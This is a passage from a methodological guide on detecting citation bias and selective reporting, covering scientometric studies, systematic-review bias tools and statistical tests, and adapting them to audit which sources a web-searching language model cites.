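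Greenberg also simulated the effect of fairer citation. He scored each paper's authority from the pattern of citations between papers, using a method that search engines use to rank web pages. The ten papers with the most authority all supported the claim. He then altered the network so that every supportive statement also acknowledged comparable critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This is partly because giving a paper more citations tends to raise its score, and the simulation doesn't show whether readers would have changed their minds. But there were enough critical data to balance the supportive data if people had cited them.

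The same pattern appeared in nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained through a freedom of information request. They contained 23 citations to primary data on the claim, and only one acknowledged critical content.

### Turning potential citations into a regression

Greenberg's count cannot show whether a paper's conclusion or something else about it affected how often it was cited. If critical papers also tend to be smaller or less relevant, authors might pass over them for that instead. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* deals with this by making each potential citation a row of data, where a potential citation is an article paired with an earlier one it could have cited. The method has five steps.

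1. List the pairs. The 36 articles form 630 pairs, but in some of these the older article appeared too late for the newer one to cite it. That left 570 potential citations.

2. Record the outcome, which is whether the newer article cited the older one. It did so in 191 cases, or 34%.

3. Record the characteristics of the older article that might predict citation, such as its conclusion, type, sample size and journal.

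4. Group the rows by citing article. An article with 80 references is more likely to cite any given source than one with ten, and the choices within one reference list are not independent. The regression therefore gives each citing article its own baseline.

5. Estimate how much each characteristic changes the odds of citation.

In symbols:

log odds of citation = overall baseline + adjustment for the citing article + b × (1 if the conclusion is positive, 0 if negative) + terms for other characteristics

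The odds ratio for a positive conclusion is e^b, and a value of 1 means no difference. A crude odds ratio requires only the counts. For example, articles concluding that swimming is linked to asthma received 115 of 276 potential citations, and those concluding the opposite received 47 of 149.

- odds for positive articles = 115/161 = 0.71
- odds for negative articles = 47/102 = 0.46
- crude odds ratio = 0.71/0.46 = 1.55

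Positive articles had a 42% probability of being cited, compared with 32% for the comparison group. They were therefore about 30% more likely to be cited, not 55% as the odds ratio of 1.55 might suggest. Odds ratios exaggerate the relative difference in probability when citation is common, as it often will be in a small pool.

Once Duyx and colleagues grouped the rows by citing article, the crude odds ratio fell to 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.3, so the data were also compatible with no effect. Adjusting for whether the older article was an empirical study or a narrative one raised it to 1.8 (1.1 to 2.9). The researchers called this main result "not robust", with good reason. When they used the conclusions that the data supported instead of those the authors drew, they found no clear effect. They had also planned to adjust for sample size, but it was so closely tied to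 article type that the results became unstable. In a further analysis that excluded the narrative articles and two unusual studies, positive articles had about three times as many citations.

Part of the effect also has a plausible innocent explanation. A productive group that builds on its own work will produce a citation pattern that looks like a preference for its conclusion. Articles that shared an author had five times the odds of citing each other. One research group wrote 12 of the 36 articles, and 11 of those were positive, while the other main group published only negative or mixed articles.

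### Results from other fields

Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, applied the same method to bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that may disrupt hormones. Their network was larger, with 169 publications and 12,432 potential citations, 808 of which were made. Publications concluding that the chemical harms health had 1.65 times the odds of being cited after adjustment for study design (1.34 to 2.03). The effect remained when the two most-cited publications were removed. Authors' standing in the field mattered more, with an odds ratio of 3.3 for the highest group, and self-citation had an odds ratio of 5.2.

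Urlings and colleagues also tested whether publications were more likely to cite others with the same outcome, and found no sign of it (odds ratio 1.06, 0.79 to 1.42). Sceptics of the harm apparently over-cited positive studies about as much as believers did. This citation bias differs from choosing sources to suit one's own argument, so an evaluator should test for both.

The clearest case of writers citing sources that match their argument comes from Leng (2018), *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*. By 1968, four randomised trials had tested whether changing the fat in people's diets protects those who already have heart disease. The investigators in one trial, from Oslo, thought it did, and those in the other three did not. No further trial that met Leng's criteria appeared before 1984, so reviewers had the same four to choose from for over 15 years. Leng found 62 reviews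 that cited at least one of them and sorted the reviews by what the reviewers concluded from the trials.

| Conclusion of the reviews | Number of reviews | Cited the Oslo trial | Share of possible citations to the other three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 28 | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 12 | 26 of 51 (51%) |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. There were only four trials, so the size of the literature poorly explains the omissions. Nor can a general preference for significant results explain why the three groups of reviews differed so much. But Leng could not tell whether reviewers formed a view and then chose the evidence, or knew only some of the trials and drew a reasonable conclusion from those. The same doubt applies to a model's answer, and resolving it requires experiments that vary the question,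 which a later section covers.

Other analyses compare the total citations that each study has received. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* (Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones, 2016) examined eight trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The two positive trials averaged 333 citations a year each, the four neutral trials 96, and the two negative trials 35. The citation rate was not related to the number of patients. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* (Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues, 2014) compared seven studies of whether stress at work leads to heart disease. Each extra 10% of reported risk was associated with 16.5 more citations in the Scopus database. The most-cited study had the lowest quality score, 4 out of 12, while the two least-cited studies scored 8.

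These gaps are large, but the samples are tiny and the citation totals are hard to interpret. The totals count citations made for any purpose, including criticism, and even unbiased researchers would often cite a trial that helped establish a treatment. Potential citations on a single claim give a fairer comparison.

In 2017 Duyx and colleagues combined the evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as other articles (1.3 to 1.8), and articles whose authors explicitly concluded that they had supported their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Gøtzsche points out that the search missed his own 1987 study, even though three of the included studies cited it. One missing study would hardly change the averages, but the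 omission suggests that the search was less complete than the researchers believed.

Reviews can also favor unsupportive trials. Gøtzsche describes a 1995 study of pneumococcal vaccine reviews, which found that unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. All seven trials from before 1980 were supportive, and six of the seven later ones were not, so reviewers may have preferred recent research. An evaluator who ignored dates would have attributed the difference in citation rates to a bias against the vaccines.

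### Applying the method to a language model

For a language model, each answer takes the place of a citing article, and each source in the candidate pool is something the answer could have cited. Two runs of the invented question, with the first matching the answer described earlier, would give 40 rows, including these:

| Question | Run | Source | Direction | Search rank | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
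| 1 | 1 | Study A | +1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Study K | -1 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Study A | +1 | 9 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Study K | -1 | 3 | Yes |

Runs sit within questions, so the regression needs an adjustment for each question as well as for each run. It also needs one for each source, because the same 20 studies come up every time:

log odds of citation = overall baseline + adjustments for question, run and source + b × direction + terms for other characteristics

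Without the adjustment for sources, repeated runs would make the results look more certain than they are. Suppose the model misses one contrary study in all 20 runs because the study's title is misleading. The regression would count this one fact about one study as 20 separate signs of bias against contrary studies.

Sources can be scored by whether they support the claim or by whether they agree with the answer's own conclusion. The first method tests for a general preference for positive findings, as in the studies of swimming and bisphenol A. The second tests whether the sources match the argument, as in Leng's study. If a model argues for yes half the time and for no the other half, and always cites only sources that agree with its answer, only the second method would show its strong bias.

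A regression also needs far more than 20 studies. Duyx and colleagues had 36 articles and could not adjust for two related characteristics at once. Combining studies from many questions would make it easier to distinguish the model's citation habits from the peculiarities of any one literature.

Gøtzsche's 1987 study used a cruder method that doesn't require regression. For each article, he checked whether the share of positive trials in its reference list was above or below the share among all trials the authors could have known. If authors had no preference, about as many articles should fall above as below, and a split as uneven as the 44 to 22 he found would occur less than 1% of the time. An evaluator could compare each answer with its pool of sources in the same way, counting each question once. This sign test ignores the size of the difference between each answer and its pool and cannot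 adjust for other factors, but it is easy to explain and apply correctly.

### What one answer can show

Fisher's exact test suits a single answer. It gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if direction had no influence on which sources the model cited. The invented answer gives this table:

| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 6 | 4 |
| Contrary | 0 | 10 |

There are 38,760 ways to choose six studies from 20, and 210 of them use only supporting studies. The probability of choosing only supporting studies at random is therefore 210/38,760 = 0.0054, or about 1 in 185. If six contrary citations would have concerned the evaluator equally, the relevant probability is twice that, or 0.011.

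The ordinary odds ratio would require dividing by zero, since the answer cites no contrary study. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell:

corrected odds ratio = (6.5 × 10.5)/(4.5 × 0.5) = 30

An odds ratio of 30 would be far larger than any in the scholarly literature, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 660, so the true preference could be anywhere from slight to overwhelming.

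The probability of 0.0054 must also be interpreted in light of how many questions were tested. An evaluator who tests 200 such questions should expect about two answers this one-sided, one in each direction, from a model that picks its six sources at random. Reporting only the worst answer from a large audit would therefore be selective, and could make random choice look like bias.

A more serious problem is that Fisher's test treats the six citations as a random draw from the pool, but a model doesn't choose sources at random. Suppose it searches for either "benefits of X" or "X no effect", with equal probability, and each query returns studies from only one side. Every answer will then cite six studies from one side and get the same low probability, although the model is equally likely to cite either side. A second or third run might reverse the result. The reader of any one answer still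 gets a one-sided account, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude from it that the model favours that side.

### How much the cited sources change between runs

Repeated runs often cite very different pages. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of pages that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet service to the small GPT-5.4 model they used for their ChatGPT tests. Two runs on the same day overlapped by 15% in the pages they cited and 2.7% in their search queries. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 pages each, but the median overlap was just over 1%, so a typical pair shared about two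 pages. The study covers a single prompt, so its figure may be extreme. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a study that found day-to-day overlaps of 34–42% across four engines.

Much of this variation probably comes from the search. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had GPT-5.4 write its answer again from an identical record of searches and results, and its decision on whether to cite a particular document changed 15% of the time. This is low compared with the turnover when a model searches again, but it still makes one answer a noisy measure of what a model does with the documents it has retrieved.

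Averages over many runs are more stable than individual answers, and they can show lasting patterns in what a model cites. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days over 90 days, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. These patterns still change over time. For ChatGPT, adjacent two-week periods shared 40% of the variation between pages of the same website, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. An evaluator should therefore finish all the runs within a few days, especially when comparing two models.

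Overlap alone cannot set the sample size, because two answers can cite entirely different pages and still lean the same way. What matters is how much the lean itself varies. Take the gap between the average direction of the cited set and that of the pool, and suppose that a pilot test finds a standard deviation of 0.4 between questions and 0.5 between runs of one question. Then:

variance of the average gap = 0.4²/questions + 0.5²/(questions × runs per question)

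| Questions | Runs per question | Answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±0.18 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±0.13 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±0.12 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±0.08 |

For an overall estimate, new questions help more than extra runs. Going from five runs to 20 barely improves the margin, since the differences between questions remain. But each new question requires a new pool, which takes a lot of work, while another run takes little. A few runs of as many questions as the evaluator can build pools for seems like a reasonable compromise. Judging the model on one particular question requires repeated runs of that question, and at these values 20 runs would give a margin of ±0.22.

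Published rules of thumb for sample size vary widely. The study of four engines proposes seven or eight repetitions per prompt as a starting point, based on a small set of Swiss queries. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) estimates that it takes 40–50 queries for Gemini, about 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for SearchGPT to narrow the estimate of a website's share of citations to a range of five percentage points. Both papers measure visibility rather than omitted evidence, so their numbers are only a rough guide.

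The two papers also differ on when to stop measuring. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends repeating the measurement until the estimate is precise enough for the decision, while *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* advises using earlier data to set the number of repetitions in advance. Setting the number in advance seems better for an audit that might accuse a model of bias, because nobody can then suspect the evaluator of stopping when the results were convenient.

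### Other reasons why a model cites a source

Scholars favour large studies, famous authors and their own work when they cite. A model's citations follow different patterns, so an evaluator has to replace some of the predictors in the regression. The obvious replacements are search rank, website, page length and recency.

Search rank is the page characteristic most strongly associated with being cited. In Chen and Koudas' tests, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Rank alone accounted for 26.8% of the variation in which pages it cited, by a standard measure of statistical fit. Adding all the other page characteristics raised this only to 32.5%.

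Being listed first probably causes only part of this, because search engines also put more relevant pages first. Selvam and Ghosh found that GPT-5.4 cited 85% of documents first seen at rank 1 and 43% at rank 5, a gap of 42 percentage points. They then swapped the positions of paired documents that supported the same fact, changing nothing else. The higher position raised a document's chance of citation by 8 points in the main test but had no effect in a second test on new pairs. The effect also seems to depend on the model. When Chen and Koudas rotated eight sources through every position, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no difference.

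A model that cites some websites more than others can appear to favour one side when it doesn't. Suppose that eight of ten supporting studies and two of ten contrary ones are on one website, and the rest are on another. If the model cites half the studies on the first website and none on the second, it will cite four supporting studies and one contrary study. That is an odds ratio of 6, although the model cites supporting and contrary studies at the same rate on each website. Chen and Koudas found a similar effect for a page feature that marketers recommend. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than other pages overall, but no more than other pages on the same website. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026), who work for a marketing firm, found similar reversals in about two million citations from four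 engines. Models may also favour websites familiar from training, somewhat as scholars favour established authors. At equal rank, ChatGPT's odds of citing a website were 1.6 times as high if its model named that website without searching.

The evidence on length and recency is less consistent. Moore and Dunne found that longer pages received more citations, while Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT preferred shorter pages at equal rank. Older pages did slightly better in Moore and Dunne's data and slightly worse in Chen and Koudas'. The median age of cited pages also differed by engine, at 5.1 months on Claude and 8.0 months on ChatGPT. By contrast, *What Gets Cited* (2026), which reports 252,000 controlled trials on six models, puts recency among the four strongest influences, along with topic match, price and position. These studies mostly concern commercial pages, and a model may treat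 medical research differently, so it would be unwise to reuse their coefficients. An evaluator can instead record the same characteristics and estimate the effects again.

Adjusting for everything available can also hide a real bias. Misemer and colleagues did not adjust for journal prestige, because positive results may help a trial get into a more prestigious journal, which then brings it more citations. If so, prestige is part of how results affect citation, and adjusting for it would understate the bias. Gøtzsche makes the same point about a study of 458 articles, in which articles with significant results were cited twice as often, but the association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for journal prestige.

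Search rank may play the same role for a model. If a search engine ranks supporting studies higher because people have linked to them more, the field's citation bias reaches the model through the ranking. The regression is therefore worth fitting twice, first without rank to estimate the bias in what readers receive, then with rank to estimate how the model chooses among sources that its search ranked equally. If a large effect disappears when rank is included, that would suggest the bias comes from the search (a later section tests each stage separately).

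### When a model cites reviews or news in place of data

Something close to Greenberg's amplification occurs when answers rely on secondary sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined citations to the 25 websites that AI search engines cited most. Government sites received 33.0% of these citations, Wikipedia 15.2%, and journal publishers and other academic sites 14.6%. Some government pages contain original data, but many of the others presumably summarise other people's research.

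An evaluator can measure amplification by tracing each cited page back to the studies it relies on. Suppose a different answer to the invented question cites two supporting trials and four sources that rely entirely on them: a narrative review, a health agency's leaflet, an encyclopedia entry and a newspaper article. Dividing the six citations by the two studies gives an amplification of 3. Counting cited pages would make this answer look well supported, and a regression limited to primary studies would leave out four of its six citations.

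Citing a review is often the right choice, though. Misemer and colleagues recommend high-quality systematic reviews as a remedy for citation bias, because one citation can then represent the whole literature. If an answer cites a review of all 20 studies and reports that they split evenly, it has represented the contrary evidence without linking to any contrary study. The evaluator should therefore record which studies each review covers and whether the answer reports the review's overall finding. An answer that cites the same review only for its favourable results should not be credited with representing the contrary evidence.

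Relying on reviews is riskier when the reviews are selective. In Greenberg's network, 95% of the citation chains passed through four reviews by one research group, and no review mentioned the critical data. A model that read only the reviews in that literature would have found only the supportive papers, even if it had cited every review it found.

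## Tests for selective reporting from systematic reviews

The studies in a candidate pool can be selective too. Researchers may measure ten outcomes in a trial and publish only the three that came out well (outcome reporting bias), or leave a whole trial unpublished because of its results (publication bias). Systematic reviewers have to judge both without seeing how the researchers chose what to report, much as an evaluator judges a model's answer. They compare a report with an earlier record of what the researchers planned, or look for statistical signs that results are missing.

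An evaluator can adapt most of these tests to answers that cite sources. The tests also help to prevent false accusations of selective quotation, because if journals had published only the trials that favoured a yes answer, even a model that quoted fairly would have no other trials to cite.

### Comparing registered outcomes with published ones

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial and its outcomes, ideally before anyone enrols. In 2005 an international committee of medical editors made registration a condition of publication, and thousands of journals claim to follow its policy. Anyone can compare the registered outcomes with the published ones. In one eye trial, the registered primary outcome (the one a trial is mainly designed to test) was sharpness of vision at six months. The paper instead reported how many people became short-sighted over three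 years.

The largest comparison, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined 89 articles that had checked about 7,000 studies, nearly all in medicine. It estimated that 29–37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50–75% had one in a secondary outcome. Results varied so much between articles that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found changes in 130 of 389 trials (33%), about half of which involved omitting a registered outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%) in gastroenterology and hepatology, most often in the timing of the measurement.

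These discrepancies are weaker evidence of selective reporting than they seem. Only 49–66% of them favoured statistically significant results, and studies with a discrepancy were, if anything, less likely to report a significant result than studies without one. Researchers change outcomes for many reasons, such as a broken instrument or a request from a journal, but only 4–19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

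Many registry entries are also too vague to check. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports that only 71 of 162 registered primary outcomes specified both how and when the researchers would measure them. Late registration is another problem because researchers who register a trial after finishing it may already know the results.

### Using a plan or a search log as the registry

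A developer can create a registry for a web-searching model, which otherwise has none. Before the first search, the model writes down the claim, the kinds of study it will accept, the outcomes it will report, and how it will choose among studies if it finds more than it can cite. The system saves this plan where the model cannot edit it. An evaluator should use the first version, because a plan revised after the model has read the studies may only describe what it went on to do.

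Suppose the plan in the invented example was to cite the six largest studies among those opened, and that four of these support yes and two are contrary. The answer replaced both contrary studies with smaller supporting ones, so it departed from the plan twice, each time in favour of yes. A plan to "cite the best evidence" would have been useless here, because almost any choice would comply with it.

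One departure from a plan proves little, as the trial registries show, so the evaluator should count how many departures go each way over many questions. If 40 answers depart from their plans, 30 towards their own conclusion and ten away from it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a model that has just written a plan may choose its sources more carefully than usual, so the result may not apply to the same model when it doesn't write a plan. The plan can also be one-sided from the start, for instance if it allows only studies of harm.

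The search log records what the model found and read, but not what it meant to cite. In this respect it is more like a doctoral dissertation than a registry, since a dissertation usually reports more than the papers drawn from it. *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews* (Littell, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that compared 79 publications on education with the dissertations behind them. Only 19 publications included every outcome from the dissertation, and significant outcomes had 2.4 times the odds of being published. An evaluator can similarly compare the documents a model opened with those it cited. In the invented example, the model cited six of the eight supporting studies it had opened and none of the four contrary ones.

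### ORBIT and the outcome matrix

Many trials have no usable registry entry. For these, reviewers can look for gaps in the published report itself, using a scheme called ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials). Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, explain how it works. The reviewer asks whether the researchers measured an outcome, whether they analysed it, and how much of the result they reported. There are nine categories for outcomes that concern a treatment's benefits:

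| Category | What the report shows | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Analysed, but the report says only that the result was not significant | High |
| B | Analysed, but the report says only that the result was significant | None |
| C | Analysed, but with too little data to combine with other trials | Low |
| D | Analysed, with no result given | High |
| E | Measured, and probably analysed but left out as not significant | High |
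| F | Measured, but probably not analysed | Low |
| G | Not mentioned, but probably measured and left out as not significant | High |
| H | Not mentioned, and probably not measured | Low |
| I | Clearly not measured | None |

Harms have their own categories. A report that states only that a side effect was significantly more common is rated high risk, because leaving out the size of a harm can make a treatment look safer. A benefit reported this way falls in category B, which is rated no risk.

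Kirkham and colleagues apply the scheme to a review of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. All 11 trials in the review reported how many patients had at least 50% fewer seizures, but only six fully reported how many had none. Both outcomes come from the same seizure counts, so the other five trials must have had the data. After a statistical adjustment for missing results, the estimated rate of becoming seizure-free fell from 3.41 times the comparison group's rate to 2.66 times. The estimate for nausea and vomiting rose from 1.50 times (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 3.15) to 1.90 times (1.08 to 3.59), which made this harm statistically significant.

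In a larger project, the ORBIT researchers suspected outcome reporting bias in at least one trial in 96 of 283 Cochrane reviews. Littell and colleagues report that 8 of 42 statistically significant results in those reviews would have lost significance after adjustment for this bias.

Reviewers set out their judgments in an outcome matrix, with a row for each study and a column for each outcome. An evaluator can build one for the studies that an answer cites. Suppose that the six studies in the invented answer measured up to three outcomes each:

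| Study | Diagnosis of Y | Symptoms | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supports, mentioned | Null, unmentioned | Not measured |
| B | Supports, mentioned | Supports, mentioned | Null, unmentioned |
| C | Supports, mentioned | Null, unmentioned | Not measured |
| D | Supports, mentioned | Null, unmentioned | Null, unmentioned |
| E | Not measured | Supports, mentioned | Supports, unmentioned |
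| F | Supports, mentioned | Null, unmentioned | Null, unmentioned |

The answer mentions seven of the eight supporting results and none of the seven null results. A reader would not learn that X had no clear effect on symptoms in four of the six studies, or on admissions in three of the four that measured them. The answer therefore quotes selectively from the studies it cites, and it also leaves out ten contrary studies.

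The matrix is easier to fill in when assessing a model than when assessing a trial. Reviewers often have to guess whether researchers measured an outcome, while an evaluator can open the cited paper and see which results the model could have mentioned. The evaluator should still check that the model had the full text, because many abstracts give only one or two outcomes.

### RoB 2: choosing among several versions of a result

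Researchers can also report an outcome in whichever way makes it look best. RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in a randomised trial, and one part of it covers this choice. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019) has three questions:

1. Did the researchers follow an analysis plan that they had finalised before they could see the results by treatment group?
2. Did they probably pick the result from several eligible measurements, such as different scales or time points, because of what it showed?
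3. Did they probably pick it from several eligible analyses of the same data for that reason?

A yes to question 2 or 3 means high risk. The risk is low if the researchers followed a plan and both of those answers are no. Any other combination of answers raises "some concerns". Reviewers can overrule these default judgments.

For example, a trial might measure depression on two scales and analyse each using either the final score or the change in score, which gives four possible results. If the researchers report only the most favourable one, the risk of bias is high. If they also measured anxiety but didn't report it, that omission doesn't affect the RoB 2 rating of the depression result. Cochrane has reviewers address the missing anxiety result when they assess the whole review, because it is a problem for anyone combining the trials.

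The questions also work for a cited answer, with small changes. Suppose one of the six studies measured Y after three, six and 12 months and found a significant effect only at three months. If the answer quotes only the three-month figure, an evaluator would probably answer yes to question 2. But the word "eligible" matters, because if the user had asked about short-term effects, the three-month figure would have been the right one to quote, whatever the model's reason for choosing it.

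### ROB-ME: whether the missing evidence matters

The ROB-ME tool (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence) is for assessing the combined result of a review. Page, Sterne and colleagues set out four steps in *ROB-ME*: choosing which combined results to assess, finding the eligible studies whose results are missing, considering whether whole studies are also missing, and judging the risk of bias.

The last step has eight questions. Four concern "known unknowns", which are studies that the reviewers found but whose results they don't have. Two of these ask whether researchers probably withheld any results because of what they showed, and whether it is unclear if any study produced a result. The other two ask whether adding the missing results in each case would notably change the combined estimate. The remaining four questions concern "unknown unknowns", which are studies the reviewers never found.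 They ask whether such studies might exist, whether those studies would have measured the outcome, whether the pattern of visible results suggests that some are missing, and whether the estimate stays similar under different assumptions about what is missing.

For a model, the known unknowns are the studies it opened but did not cite. Adding the four contrary ones to the six it cited would lower the average evidence direction from +1 to (6 - 4)/10 = 0.2, so "yes" would no longer be a safe conclusion. If the model had opened 40 supporting studies and left out four contrary ones, adding them would lower the average much less. Checking how much omissions affect the conclusion seems a good way to avoid treating them all as equally serious.

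The unknown unknowns are the contrary studies that the model never opened. Cochrane's *Introducing ROB ME tool* tells reviewers to be more concerned if nobody searched a study register, or if the search could find studies only when they reported a particular outcome. A model that searches for "X raises risk of Y" may miss contrary studies for a similar reason. This half of the tool mostly doesn't apply when a user gives the model a fixed set of documents.

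Reviewers often disagree when they use such tools. Littell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.30 for the selective reporting part of RoB 2 in a test on 70 studies, and 0.13 for the same part of its predecessor. They found no figures on agreement for ORBIT. When two of them tried to reproduce the ratings of selective reporting in a prominent review, they agreed with the original on only 7% of 41 studies. An evaluator who borrows the questions should therefore have two people answer them separately and publish their reasons. (A later section covers how well software does at risk-of-bias assessment.)

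### Funnel plots and Egger's test

When there is no plan, log or protocol, reviewers can look for signs of selection in the results themselves. A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimate of the effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error, which measures the estimate's imprecision, on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides and large ones should lie close together, forming an upside-down funnel.

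Selection can make the funnel lopsided. To be statistically significant, an estimate must be at least about 1.96 times its standard error. A large study with a standard error of 0.1 therefore needs an estimate of at least 0.20, while a small one with a standard error of 0.3 needs at least 0.59. If only significant studies are visible, the small ones will all show big effects.

Egger's test looks for this by fitting a line:

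estimate = a + b × standard error

Each study is weighted by 1/(standard error)², so precise studies count for more. The test checks whether the slope, b, differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If the fitted line were estimate = 0.05 + 2 × standard error, the expected estimate would be 0.25 for a study with a standard error of 0.1 and 0.65 for one with a standard error of 0.3. Some analysts treat the value at a standard error of zero, here 0.05, as the effect corrected for bias.

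The test assumes that, without selection, small and large studies would find the same effect on average, but they often don't. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, by Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, lists other reasons for a lopsided plot, including poorer methods in small studies, higher-risk patients in early trials, and chance. It gives the example of magnesium for heart attack patients. Small trials suggested that magnesium saved lives, but a very large trial then found no benefit. The funnel plot was clearly lopsided, but many of the favourable small trials were not statistically significant, so publication bias could not be the whole explanation.

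Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for funnel plot asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, or with studies of similar size, because these would all lie at about the same height on the plot. If the true effect varies a lot between studies, even ten may be far too few. With odds ratios, Egger's original test can also give false positives because the estimate and its standard error are mathematically linked. A negative result doesn't rule out bias, since the tests often miss it.

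The invented answer cites six studies, which is too few for Egger's test to be useful. A long research report may cite dozens of sources, but few of them will estimate the same effect. A funnel plot can still help if the evaluator has a candidate pool. Plotting all 20 studies in the pool and filling in the points for the cited ones would show whether the model had taken them from one side of the funnel, and the evaluator would not have to infer anything about missing studies.

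### Selection models

A selection model starts from the results researchers would get if everyone reported everything, then estimates how much more visible some of those results are than others. In general form:

chance of seeing a result = chance of the result without selection × w(result) / average w

Here w is the relative chance that a result becomes visible. In the simplest version, w is 1 for significant results and some lower number for the rest. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result, given the true effect and the study's size. If every study has the same power, then:

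share of visible results that are significant = power / (power + w × (1 - power))

With 60% power and w = 0.2, the share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 88%, although only 60% of the studies carried out were significant.

Analysts often estimate the average effect, how much the true effect varies, and w together. This requires a fair number of studies, including some without significant results. If all six cited studies are significant, the best-fitting value of w is zero, which would mean that all null results were suppressed. The model would give this estimate even if nobody had suppressed any results. With so little data, it is more sensible to assume several values of w and see how much the conclusion changes. Page and colleagues include selection models in ROB-ME for this kind of check.

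*Meta-analysis using effect size distributions of only statistically significant studies* introduced a related method, p-uniform, which uses only the significant results and needs no data on missing studies. It relies on the fact that significant p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, and that more of them lie close to zero as the effect gets stronger. The method suits an answer that cites only significant trials, but it assumes that selection depended only on whether a result was significant. A model that picked the most impressive of the significant trials would break this assumption.

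For a cited answer, w is the chance that the model cites a non-significant study relative to the chance that it cites a significant one. An evaluator with a candidate pool can find w by counting how many studies of each kind the model cited. If the ten contrary studies are all null results, the model cited 0% of the non-significant studies and 60% of the significant ones. The regression on potential citations makes the same comparison while allowing for other differences between the studies.

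### The test of excess significance

Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a simpler test in 2007, in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. It compares the observed number of significant studies (O) with the number to expect from their power (E). For each study:

power = Φ(true effect / standard error - 1.96)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula ignores the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. A study with a standard error of 0.2 and a true effect of 0.44 has a power of Φ(0.24), or about 60%. E is the sum of the studies' powers.

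Suppose that each of the six trials in the invented answer has 60% power and all six are significant.

- expected number = 6 × 0.6 = 3.6
- observed number = 6
- probability of six out of six = 0.6⁶ = 0.047

Complete and honest reporting of six such trials would therefore produce results this good about one time in 21. Many researchers treat a probability of 0.10 or less as a sign of excess, as *Risk of cancer in periodontal disease* does, and the answer would fail by that standard. The test also makes some allowance for large studies, because their higher power raises E if the model tends to select them.

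The test is useful for auditing models because it requires no candidate pool. An evaluator can run it with only the answer and the cited trials. Its weakness is that power depends on the true effect, which nobody knows.

| Assumed power of each trial | Probability that all six are significant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 |
| 60% | 0.047 |
| 70% | 0.118 |
| 80% | 0.262 |
| 90% | 0.531 |

A modest change in the assumed true effect can reverse the test's result. *Risk of cancer in periodontal disease* uses the largest study's estimate as the true effect, then repeats the test with the combined estimate from all the studies. Selection has probably inflated the cited trials' own estimates, so using them makes power look higher than it is. The test will then miss some bias, but any excess it still finds is more convincing. In *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, which examined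 psychology experiments on reminders of money, 86% of results in one group of studies were significant. Average power was 68% using the studies' own estimates and 55% using the combined estimate, so there appeared to be an excess of significant results either way.

Varied studies cause another problem. If the true effect differs from trial to trial, power at the average effect is not the same as average power. Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance*, therefore build the variation into the expected share of significant results:

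expected share = Φ((average effect - 1.96 × standard error) / √(standard error² + variance of true effects))

With an average effect of 0.2, a standard error of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the true effects, the expected share of significant positive results is 25%. Ignoring the variation in true effects would give 17% and could produce a false alarm. In simulations by Stanley and colleagues, such tests often did better than Egger's test and the three-part selection model. Replication Index's *Power Failure* (2026), a post on a statistics blog that promotes a rival method, objects that one of the new tests treats the variation as extra uncertainty and so misses real bias. Both claims can be true, since a test can do better than Egger's and still miss a lot of bias.

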